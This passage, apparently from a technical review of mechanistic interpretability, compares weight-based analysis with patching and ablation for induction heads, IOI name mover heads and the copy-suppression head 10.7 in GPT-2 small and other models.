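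Adhikari trained several models on simplified IOI, and one with a single layer and two heads solved it perfectly. The first head is a plain copying head, judging by its OV eigenvalues. Half of the second head's OV eigenvalues are positive, and half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari then compared each head's output with the embeddings of the two names. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the embeddings, and the second head's was closest to their difference. So the head whose weights most clearly indicate copying mainly supports both names, much like the single head in the smaller model. The second head distinguishes the correct name from the wrong one, though it also contributes something to the sum.

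Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each and tested its composition directly, by subtracting the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. This model therefore depends mostly on Q- and V-composition, whereas an induction head depends on K-composition. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models trained on ordinary text, but other two-layer models may not build them. Adhikari's eigenvalues come from the one-layer model and the composition tests from the two-layer model, so the two results can't be used to check each other.

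### A map of GPT-2 small from its weights

Pretrained models with many layers and MLPs are a harder test. Wang computed composition scores in seven of them for every pair of heads where one can feed the other in a later layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs, each with a score for K-, Q- and V-composition. Wang also computed similar scores for individual neurons, and calls the full set of scores a communication map.

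For K-composition, 55% of the pairs score well above chance and another 34% well below, so comparing scores with chance does little to narrow the selection. Wang therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same type and the same number of layers apart, and kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities.

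For each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10), the earlier head with the highest K-composition score is 4.11, which attends to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in their two-layer model. The clustering also put all five induction heads in the same community of 30 heads, and did so again in each of ten runs with different random seeds.

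Wang describes this as recovering the induction wiring blind. That is accurate for the wiring, but the labels of the five induction heads come from their attention on repeated random tokens. Given those heads, Wang can identify the right partner from the weights, but doesn't show that the five could have been picked out of 144 the same way. Elhage and colleagues read both the matching and the copying from weights, so their label relies more fully on the weights.

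### Removing the heads on the map

Wang tested the community on the task that defines induction, in which the model reads a block of 128 random tokens and then the same block again. GPT-2 small's average loss falls from 12.61 nats in the first block to 0.21 in the second, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 80% for the correct token. The difference of 12.40 nats measures copying. Wang then mean-ablated chosen sets of heads, recorded how much of the difference disappeared, and compared each set with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

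| Heads removed | Number | Copying destroyed | Median random set | Worst random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without the five induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The 94.7% in the last row overstates what the map contributed. Wang chose this community because it contained the five induction heads, and ablating those alone destroys 60.8% of copying, so any set that included them would easily beat a random set. The row above is a better test because it leaves them out. Ablating its 25 heads destroys 72.9% of copying, while ablating the most damaging random set destroys 3.5%. Here a grouping drawn from weights picks out heads that matter together, and nobody would have labelled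 most of them as induction heads.

The two methods agree poorly on individual heads. Head 4.11 ranks first by weights as a source for every induction head, yet removing it destroys only 1.9% of copying. That's more than any of its random controls, but a researcher who ranked heads by single ablations would hardly call it essential. In the table, removing the other 24 heads destroys 13.5% of copying, so the two effects add up to about 15%, but removing all 25 heads together destroys 72.9%. Presumably, removing head 4.11 alone has little effect because some of the others can supply the previous-token information. Heimersheim and Nanda warned that noising misses heads in cases like this.

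I think this is the most plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The 24 heads alone are not an unusual set, since one random set of the same size destroyed 36.1%. Wang also ablated whole heads, so the results don't show how much of the effect passes from head 4.11 to the induction heads' keys. To test the explanation, one could remove all 25 heads and restore only head 4.11, or use path patching on that route. If the interpretation of the weights is right, restoring the head should bring back much of the copying.

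Scores for neurons also identify a large group that matters for copying, but no small one. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they feed the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced copying by 0.6%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with a median of 0.1% for random sets.

### The same test in other models

Wang repeated the ablation in five more models, but only some have random controls good enough to interpret. The contrast is clearest in GPT-2 medium, where the community of 47 heads accounts for 93.4% of copying and random sets account for 2.0%. It is weaker in Pythia-160M, where the community accounts for 86.2% and random sets matched by layer account for 27.4%. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing a random quarter destroys over 20% of copying.

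The result for Pythia-2.8B is harder to interpret because the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many for Wang to build a separate control with the same number of heads in each layer. Random sets drawn from outside the community destroyed 2.9%, compared with 97.1% for the community, but the heads in those sets were distributed differently across the layers. In GPT-Neo, random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1%, almost as much as the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat.

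GPT-2 medium also shows that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its importance. The model's five strongest induction heads, chosen by their attention on repeated random tokens, account for only 4.7% of its copying on the same kind of input. In GPT-2 large the figure is 3.6%. These heads do attend to the right tokens, but other heads can evidently do the copying without them.

All these tests use text that consists only of a repetition, which practically forces the model to use its copying mechanism. Wang cautions that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic", so two heads may have a strong channel that carries nothing on a given input. Heads can also use the same mechanism for a different purpose. In IOI, for example, the induction heads help other heads locate the repeated name instead of writing the answer themselves.

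### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads became famous because *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, argued that they may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions. The paper measures this ability as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token and its loss at the 500th. It labels induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so its ablations, even where convincing, don't test whether heads identified from their weights are important.

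The evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for larger models with MLPs. In the small models, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that removing induction heads reduced in-context learning. For larger models, they relied heavily on the fact that induction heads form during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. Something else that develops in that period could explain both.

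The attention-only models merit separate treatment because their direct path from embedding to logits depends only on the current token, so any use of earlier text must come through the attention heads. With the attention patterns fixed, the heads' contributions are nearly additive, so removing one head is a principled way to measure its share. In a two-layer model, the only serious alternatives to induction heads are plain copying heads, which copy earlier tokens whether or not there is a match. Like the earlier ablation, though, this design is limited because it credits the induction head with copying but gives the previous-token head no credit for determining where the induction head attends.

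These ablations show how much the results depend on the measure of in-context learning. Removing most of the other heads seemed to increase it. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. Removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction might raise the early loss to 3.4 and the late loss to 2.8, because the longer context lets the model recover some of the damaged predictions by copying. The difference rises to 0.6, although the model is worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues give an explanation of this kind.

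When attention patterns aren't fixed, or the model has MLPs, the heads' contributions are no longer additive. Olsson and colleagues describe in-context learning in those cases as a complicated function of which heads one removes. They suggest that an MLP might rely on two heads but still work reasonably well with one. Four years later, Wang's results for head 4.11 seem to show the same problem among attention heads.

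### Few-shot tasks

A few-shot prompt gives the model several examples of a task and then a new case, such as ten words with their antonyms followed by an eleventh word. Many people use "in-context learning" to mean the ability to answer the new case from the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether induction heads are responsible for this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

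They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the prompt is demonstrating. They identified both kinds by running the model, not from its weights. They found induction heads with the usual attention test on repeated blocks of 50 random tokens, and function-vector heads with activation patching. For the patching, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

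The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models the two sets had no head in common, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top 10% of induction heads also removes many function-vector heads.

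Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts for each. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. They then repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

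The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their causal effect on few-shot tasks, and selected induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Although they used 26 tasks to score the heads and others to test them, a causal test on similar tasks should still predict the effect of an ablation better than attention on random tokens. This advantage can't explain why removing induction heads was no worse than removing random ones. But the ablation spared heads that score highly on both measures, and these might include heads whose matching and copying were useful for the tasks.

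The order reversed for token-loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. The two papers are therefore less contradictory than they look, because induction heads can help a model predict the later parts of a long text while contributing little to its accuracy on a list of examples.

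These results are compatible with reading induction heads from their weights. A copying OV matrix can directly raise the logits only of tokens that the head attends to, and the antonym of the eleventh word usually isn't in the prompt, so a correct reading of the weights gives no reason to expect such a head to write the answer. The studies are evidence against treating attention on random tokens as a sign of importance on other tasks, as many papers do.

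Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that these heads switch from induction to a more effective mechanism. The heads may instead still do both, with lower induction scores because their attention is now more varied, but Yin and Steinhardt doubt this because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot.

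Their induction score measures only where a head attends, so it can't show whether a head that loses its induction attention keeps a copying OV matrix. If it does, its weights would still show a capacity that it no longer uses much. The Pythia models have public checkpoints from throughout training, so one could check this by computing copy scores for the same heads at the same steps.

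## Name mover heads in GPT-2 small

Few studies of induction heads compare weights and patching on the same heads. In 2022, Wang and colleagues made that comparison for the heads that write the answer in indirect object identification. The two methods agreed closely, and this is now the best-known match. But Wang and colleagues looked at the weights only after patching had singled out five heads, which limits what the match can show.

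### Patching the route to the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, path-patching the direct route from each of the 144 heads to the logits at the last token, "to". A few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output towards the correct name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally have the opposite effect, since patching either one raised the logit difference.

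Later experiments found the same heads by other methods. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patches in the denoising direction and lets later layers respond. The three heads that did the most to restore the answer were again 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, and 10.7 again had a strong negative effect. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks heads with a new gradient-based method that needs no counterfactual sentence. It gave the three helpful heads an average rank of 2.3 (the best possible is 2), while EAP-IG, which uses gradients to approximate patching, gave them 6.3. The evidence that these heads are important therefore doesn't depend on path patching alone, but neither experiment identified them from their weights.

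### Testing whether the heads copy

Patching shows which answer a head favours, but not how the head does it. A head could favour Mary by attending to "Mary" and copying the name, or by attending to "John" and lowering John's logit. Head 9.7, a minor contributor that Wang and colleagues found later, attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. To tell which mechanism the three helpful heads use, they checked where those heads attend, and found that an average of 0.59 of their attention goes to the correct name. They hypothesised that these heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them name mover heads. They then tested the copying in two ways.

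The first test used the heads' actual outputs on IOI sentences, which reflect everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream. If a head copies names, its output should point further along the unembedding vector of "Mary" the more it attends to "Mary", and likewise for "John". Across 500 samples, the correlation between attention to a name and output along that name's direction was above 0.81, so attention accounts for at least 66% of the variance in that output (0.81 squared). This doesn't quite prove copying, because a head that attended to "Mary" but picked up Mary's identity from some other position would show the same correlation.

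The second test, the copy score, removes that ambiguity by giving the OV matrix one name at a time. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, Wang and colleagues first reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so a high score means the name is among the tokens the head suppresses most.

| Heads | Test | Score | Average head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy score | above 95% | under 20% |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Copy score with the sign reversed | 98% | 12% |

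For all five heads, you can correctly predict the direction of the patching effect from the OV matrix if you already know that the head attends more to Mary than to John. Wang and colleagues called 10.7 and 11.10 negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident mistake greatly increases the training loss. Later work found that 10.7 suppresses copying much more generally.

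### Why the order of discovery matters

The copy score was a real test of the three heads. If they had worked like 9.7, they would have had low copy scores despite their positive effect on the answer. Passing the test confirms that these heads, which patching had already chosen as important for IOI, copy names. It doesn't show that heads that copy names are important for IOI, which someone who started from the weights would need to know.

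The result supports the second claim more strongly if few other heads have high copy scores, but the average gives little indication of how many do. If the average of under 20% covers all 144 heads, their scores add up to less than 28.8, so as many as 30 heads could have scores of 95%, only three of them name movers. If those 30 were spread across the model, three heads picked at random from the whole model would all be among them about 0.8% of the time. If the 30 were all in the last four layers and the three were picked from those layers, this would happen about 23% of the time. The match would be impressive in the first case and fairly ordinary in the second, though both are extreme cases that the average allows, not estimates.

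In 2024, Elhelo and Geva scored every head in GPT-2 small for name copying, based on the head's parameters. Their method labels all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them, so a search of the weights could have found all five. But the method also gives head 8.11 a score of 0.88, and a researcher with only the weights would have had no reason to exclude it, even though it isn't part of Wang and colleagues' account of the task.

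Even this search drew partly on the earlier patching, because name copying was already a known function of attention heads when Elhelo and Geva chose which relations to test. They also found that each of the five heads implements many other relations, so someone who began with the weights might not have chosen the label "name mover", which describes what the heads do on IOI.

The copy scores also helped Wang and colleagues choose their next patching experiments. Because the scores suggested that the name movers pass on whatever they attend to, they concentrated on heads that influence the name movers' queries and didn't look for heads that influence their values.

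### What the copy score leaves out

The copy score here depends on more than the weights, because the vector that goes into the OV matrix comes from running the model's first layer on a sentence. That vector includes the output of the first layer's attention heads as well as its MLP, so it can contain some information about the surrounding words. Passing the bare embedding through the first MLP, as *Copy Suppression* does, would avoid this. These heads score above 95%, so the choice probably makes little difference for them, though it might matter for a head near a cut-off.

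The score also leaves out what the layers between the first MLP and the name mover add. The correlation test includes these contributions because it uses the residual stream that the head actually receives. Both copying tests compare the head's output directly with the unembedding, so they leave out its effects through later MLPs, which path patching includes.

A more serious omission is the attention pattern, since the name movers' OV matrices would copy "John" as readily as "Mary". Reading the QK matrix as well wouldn't be enough to tell which name a head would copy. As in Zhang and Nanda's swap, the activations at the opening "Mary and John" are the same whichever name the sentence later repeats, so the keys there are the same too. If a name mover attends more to the opening "Mary" when John is repeated and to the opening "John" when Mary is repeated, the difference has to come from its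 query at the last token.

That query depends on what earlier heads have written at that position. Wang and colleagues traced this influence to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called S-inhibition heads. When they patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Explaining the choice of name from weights would therefore require reading several heads together, as with induction heads.

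*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to split the weights of head 9.6 into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. One part responds strongly to the first token of any text. Another separates names from action words, with average activations of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". A third responds to names and tends to respond more to a first mention than to a repeat. In one sentence, its activation was 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second.

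The third part doesn't seem enough to explain why 9.6 avoids repeated names. If it affects attention, it could turn the head away from the second "John", but the first "John" would still draw as much attention as "Mary". Ahmad and colleagues also don't establish what each part does causally. They chose the parts by learning which ones preserve the model's predictions on the task, so their method also combines reading weights with running the model.

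### How much of the model the circuit reproduces

The name movers are the last step in a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to this circuit and grouped them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in IOI | Weights tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the correct name | OV |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the correct name's logit | OV |
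| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn name movers away from the repeated name | None |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect the repeated name | None |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeated name | None |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Supply the induction heads | None |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are missing | None |

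The number of heads differs between versions of Wang and colleagues' paper. The abstracts for ICLR 2023 and the 2022 NeurIPS workshop give 28 heads in seven classes, while the full text from November 2022 gives 26 and names each one. The abstracts don't list the heads, so they don't show which two account for the difference. *Beyond Patching* uses the list of 26 as its reference.

To test the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's logit difference, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no assigned role. They did not ablate the MLPs. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from its normal 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of it.

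The 87% is weaker evidence for this particular list of heads than it seems. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the negative or backup name movers and with fewer of the heads that detect repetition. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the circuit they proposed. Some of the omissions probably cancel out, which would explain the close match. Removing the two negative name movers from the larger circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's, so leaving them out can compensate for missing helpful heads.

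Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model still behave similarly after both lose the same heads. They behaved similarly when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the other 87% figure is a coincidence). One such set consists of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. The circuit therefore describes the intact model well but leaves out some of the heads that can compensate when others are removed. Removing all three name movers lowers the full model's logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over.

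Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the figure also depends on how one ablates the rest of the model. Scores were lower when they patched in activations from single counterfactual sentences instead of averages, and also when they ablated the outside heads without regard to position. Scores were much higher when they ablated the connections missing from the circuit instead of whole heads. The version they consider closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%.

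The percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores with the second. The scores also varied widely across sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

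None of these versions tests whether the name movers copy. The heads in the circuit run with their own weights, so the circuit would be equally faithful if its labels were wrong. One could test the label by replacing the OV matrices of the three name movers with an idealised copying matrix and checking whether the logit difference persists, much as Bhargav and Gu did with QK matrices in their small model.

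### Checks that Wang and colleagues left undone

Wang and colleagues tested the weights of only five of the 26 heads, and only their OV matrices. They list further checks that they omitted for lack of time. For the duplicate token heads, they would have tested whether the QK matrix matches a token's embedding with itself and whether the OV matrix copies information about position. For the induction heads, they would have repeated Elhage and colleagues' analysis of copying and K-composition. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

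Wang's 2026 communication map, computed from weights alone, ranks head 4.11 as the strongest source for induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. In the IOI study, path patching into the induction heads' keys had also identified 4.11, along with 2.2. This is a second match between weights and patching in the same circuit, and it concerns a connection between heads rather than what one head writes.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 components. Each component reads one direction, writes another, and is active only for some tokens. In induction head 5.5, they found a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to tokens following names. Removing the pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction attention. They also found a component in duplicate token head 3.0 that responds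 to repeated names, and traced a connection from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of the name movers.

This gives the circuit some of the parameter-level detail it lacked in 2022, including a possible account of how the name movers' queries get their information. However, the decomposition isn't strictly read from the weights, because Cao and colleagues trained it on the model's activations, which also determine when each component is on. They argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions to show which one the model uses. Their components are also coarser than the task requires. The one in head 5.5 marks any token that follows a name, but solving IOI requires finding the token that follows "John".

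## A head that suppresses copying

Head 10.7 is called a "negative name mover" because it lowers the correct name's logit in IOI. It also looks like an anti-induction head, because on repeated random tokens it lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would raise. Both labels come from running the model on narrow prompts where copying gives the right answer, so the head seems harmful in both cases.

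McDougall, Conmy and colleagues argued in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that the head does one job on all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a token that appears in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit.

### How the mechanism works

The paper's example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again at the last token, "and", because words that have appeared once often reappear. This prediction means that the residual stream there points along the unembedding vector of "love", and head 10.7 computes its query from that residual stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its OV matrix then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the top prediction.

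The prediction controls the size of the effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the phrase has six tokens, all with an attention score of 0, and the prediction raises the score of "love" to 2. "Love" then gets e² / (e² + 5), or about 60% of the attention. If full attention would lower its logit by 4, the head lowers it by 2.4. Without the prediction, "love" would get a sixth of the attention and its logit would fall by only 0.7.

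The same rule explains both older labels. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. On repeated random tokens, the induction heads predict the token that came next in the earlier block, and head 10.7 lowers that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models on both tasks. Among heads with positive suppression scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first on each.

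They also looked for the pattern in OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model's loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if a single token in the context met three conditions:

- It was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before the head.
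- It was one of the two tokens the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% qualified. In one, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" continues with "passwords", but the model might have repeated "Adobe". This evidence is behavioural and covers only the cases where the head matters most. The weights allow a check across the whole vocabulary.

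### What the OV matrix writes

Wang and colleagues had found that the head's OV matrix suppresses names. McDougall and colleagues extended the test to all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, using the first MLP's output for each token as its effective embedding. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits fall most in 84.70% of cases, and among the 5% of the vocabulary whose logits fall most in 98.86%.

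The choice of embedding matters here, and they justified theirs with an experiment. When they subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently get a token's identity mainly from what the first MLP writes.

Many of the tokens that fail the test are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". These words are common regardless of what came before, so earlier layers probably rarely copy them, which leaves little for a suppressing head to correct. Their unembedding vectors also tend to be short, which could explain the failures just as well.

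This interpretation of the weights also holds on real text. McDougall and colleagues examined pairs of tokens in OpenWebText where the head put more than 10% of its attention from one token on the other. In 78.24% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten that the head's output suppressed most. That is close to the 84.70% found from the weights, even though the head's real input also carries information from nine more layers.

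### What the QK matrix matches

A weight reading of the QK matrix usually pairs one token's embedding with another's. Copy suppression requires something different, because the query should depend on the token the model is about to output, whatever the current token is. McDougall and colleagues therefore put an unembedding vector on the query side and an effective embedding on the key side:

N = Uᵀ · W_QK · Êᵀ,

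where each row of Ê is one token's effective embedding. The entry in row t and column s is the attention score that the head gives to token s when the model predicts only token t. In 95.72% of the rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal. In other words, if you give the head a pure prediction of almost any token, it prefers that token to the whole of the rest of the vocabulary.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that just looks for earlier copies of the current token might show the same diagonal. To check this, effective embeddings were used on both sides, and head 10.7's match became much weaker. Duplicate token head 3.0, which looks for earlier copies, matches better with effective embeddings on both sides. The name movers don't match well under any of the combinations tested. Adding the query and key biases made almost no difference for head 10.7.

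McDougall and colleagues also used the same reading as a search, computing it for every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that write most strongly against the correct name in IOI. The model has 384 heads, so two picked at random would both be in that group about once in 25,000 tries, or once in 2,700 if picked only from the last eight layers. The scan measures whether attention follows predictions, so it isn't designed to favour heads that lower a logit. However, the IOI ranking uses each head's direct contribution to the logits and doesn't show the effect of removing it.

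### Removing everything except copy suppression

A diagonal in each matrix shows that the head can suppress copying. To measure how much of the head's behavior on ordinary text is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. The ablation keeps the model's own attention pattern and separately handles the vector that the head writes from each earlier token.

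1. The ablation replaces the vector with its average, unless the earlier token is among the 5% of tokens in the context that the model predicts most strongly at that point.
2. If the vector survives, the ablation keeps only the part that lies along the earlier token's own unembedding vector, and only if this part lowers the token's logit.

They compared the model's predictions before and after using the KL divergence, Σ p · log(p / q), where p is the original probability of each token and q is its probability after the change. It is zero if nothing changed. The share of the head's effect that the account explains is

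1 − (average divergence under the selective ablation) / (average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is mean-ablated).

For example, if deleting the direct effect gave an average divergence of 0.100 and the selective ablation gave 0.023, the account would explain 77%. The actual figure on OpenWebText was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where deleting the head changed the predictions most. Both figures leave out the head's influence through later layers, but most of its effect on the loss is direct.

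The share depends on which parts of the head's behaviour the researchers restrict.

| Restriction on head 10.7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only the source tokens (step 1) | 95.2% |
| Only the written vector (step 2) | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from predictions alone, nothing else restricted | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a fitted adjustment for each token | 61% |

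The headline figure is easy to overinterpret because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the selective ablation preserved only 52% of every logit change, it would leave 0.48², or 23%, of the divergence and still score 77%. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers, but many of those heads also scored above 50%, so a score of 50% would be poor evidence that a head suppresses copying.

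Other metrics also give different results. The account explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change regardless of sign. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the first measure, and there is much room for this because head 10.7 increases the loss on almost as many tokens as it decreases it. KL divergence has a different limitation, because it gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable, even where one of them was the correct answer.

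### What the remainder might be

Most of the unexplained 23% comes from restricting what the head writes. One likely reason is that the head suppresses related words as well as exact copies. After attending to "prisons", it may lower "prison" more than "prisons". In 42% of the OpenWebText pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as one with a different ending, capitalisation or leading space. The selective ablation keeps only the direction of the exact token, so it captures the suppression of variants only to the extent that their vectors are similar to that token's.

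The bottom two rows of the table point to a bigger gap than the 76.9% suggests. The selective ablation uses the attention that the head actually paid, so it doesn't test whether the QK reading explains that attention. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the residual stream along each token's unembedding vector, they recovered just 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%, but the fitted scales and offsets don't come from the weights.

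So the head mostly attends to tokens that the model predicts, but the query that makes it do so contains more than the prediction. Nobody has identified the rest, which may still serve the same function. The improved version failed worst in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of those, the head's main target was a capitalised word, which suggests that the method misses some predictions of names rather than that the head has a second function.

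*All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the project, describes how McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023) came to believe that the prediction was the main input to the query. For a long time they ran only experiments that supported the idea, and they dropped it after intervening on the query. The 95.72% figure was correct for the QK matrix, but it applied to an idealised input unlike any the head receives.

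### Suppression and self-repair

Copy suppression automatically produces self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for the removal of an earlier one. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to Mary's logit and head 10.7 responds by subtracting 1.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If you ablate the name mover, the model is no longer predicting "Mary" by the time head 10.7 runs, so the head has nothing to suppress. Mary's logit falls by 1.5 instead of 3, and the ablation understates the name mover's direct contribution by half.

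To measure how much this matters in IOI, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and recorded how each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. A head's share of self-repair is its change divided by the total change over all later heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. Backup heads, which start to copy the name when the name movers are ablated, accounted for much of the rest.

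Weights and activations both support this explanation. The evidence from weights comes from multiplying each name mover's OV matrix by each later head's QK matrix, with effective embeddings on both sides, and examining the block for 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend more to that name, and the backup heads attend less. The evidence from activations comes from replacing what the name movers send to the negative heads with activations from a sentence with unrelated names. The negative heads normally attend more to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. After the patch, this difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

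The query problem also arises with head 10.7. The name movers cause the suppression, partly because the component of their output along Mary's unembedding vector draws head 10.7's attention towards "Mary". But the component at right angles to that vector contributes slightly more, so the simplest weight-based account of how the name movers cause the suppression covers less than half of the signal.

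One negative head can also compensate for the other. If head 10.7 doesn't lower a token's logit, the prediction is still in the residual stream when head 11.10 reads it, and head 11.10 suppresses it more. Ablating head 10.7 alone therefore understates its effect.

### Facts against copied falsehoods

Work from 2025 tested the account on prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Ortu and colleagues had found in 2024 that heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small favour the fact by suppressing the false answer. Their finding left open whether the heads respond to the falsehood or to the copying.

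*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two explanations by putting true statements in the prompt. It found that strengthening the heads can also inhibit the correct answer when the prompt states it, which we would expect if the heads suppress copying in general, but not if they suppress only falsehoods. The label "factual recall head" would therefore be another case of a narrow test making a head look specialised.

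The intervention is fairly crude. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the head's attention to the stated answer by a constant, and facts won most often in GPT-2 when the constant was 10. Multiplying by 10 pushes any attention share above a tenth past 1, which can't happen when the model runs normally. With larger constants, the model increasingly gave answers that were neither the fact nor the falsehood.

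They also found that the effect depends on the prompt's topic, as did Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. More than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 concern vehicles or computers, and strengthening the two heads was ineffective on topics with few prompts. In some prompts, the name of the thing asked about also includes the right answer, as it would in a question about who makes the Apple A5 chip, so the model could answer correctly by copying.

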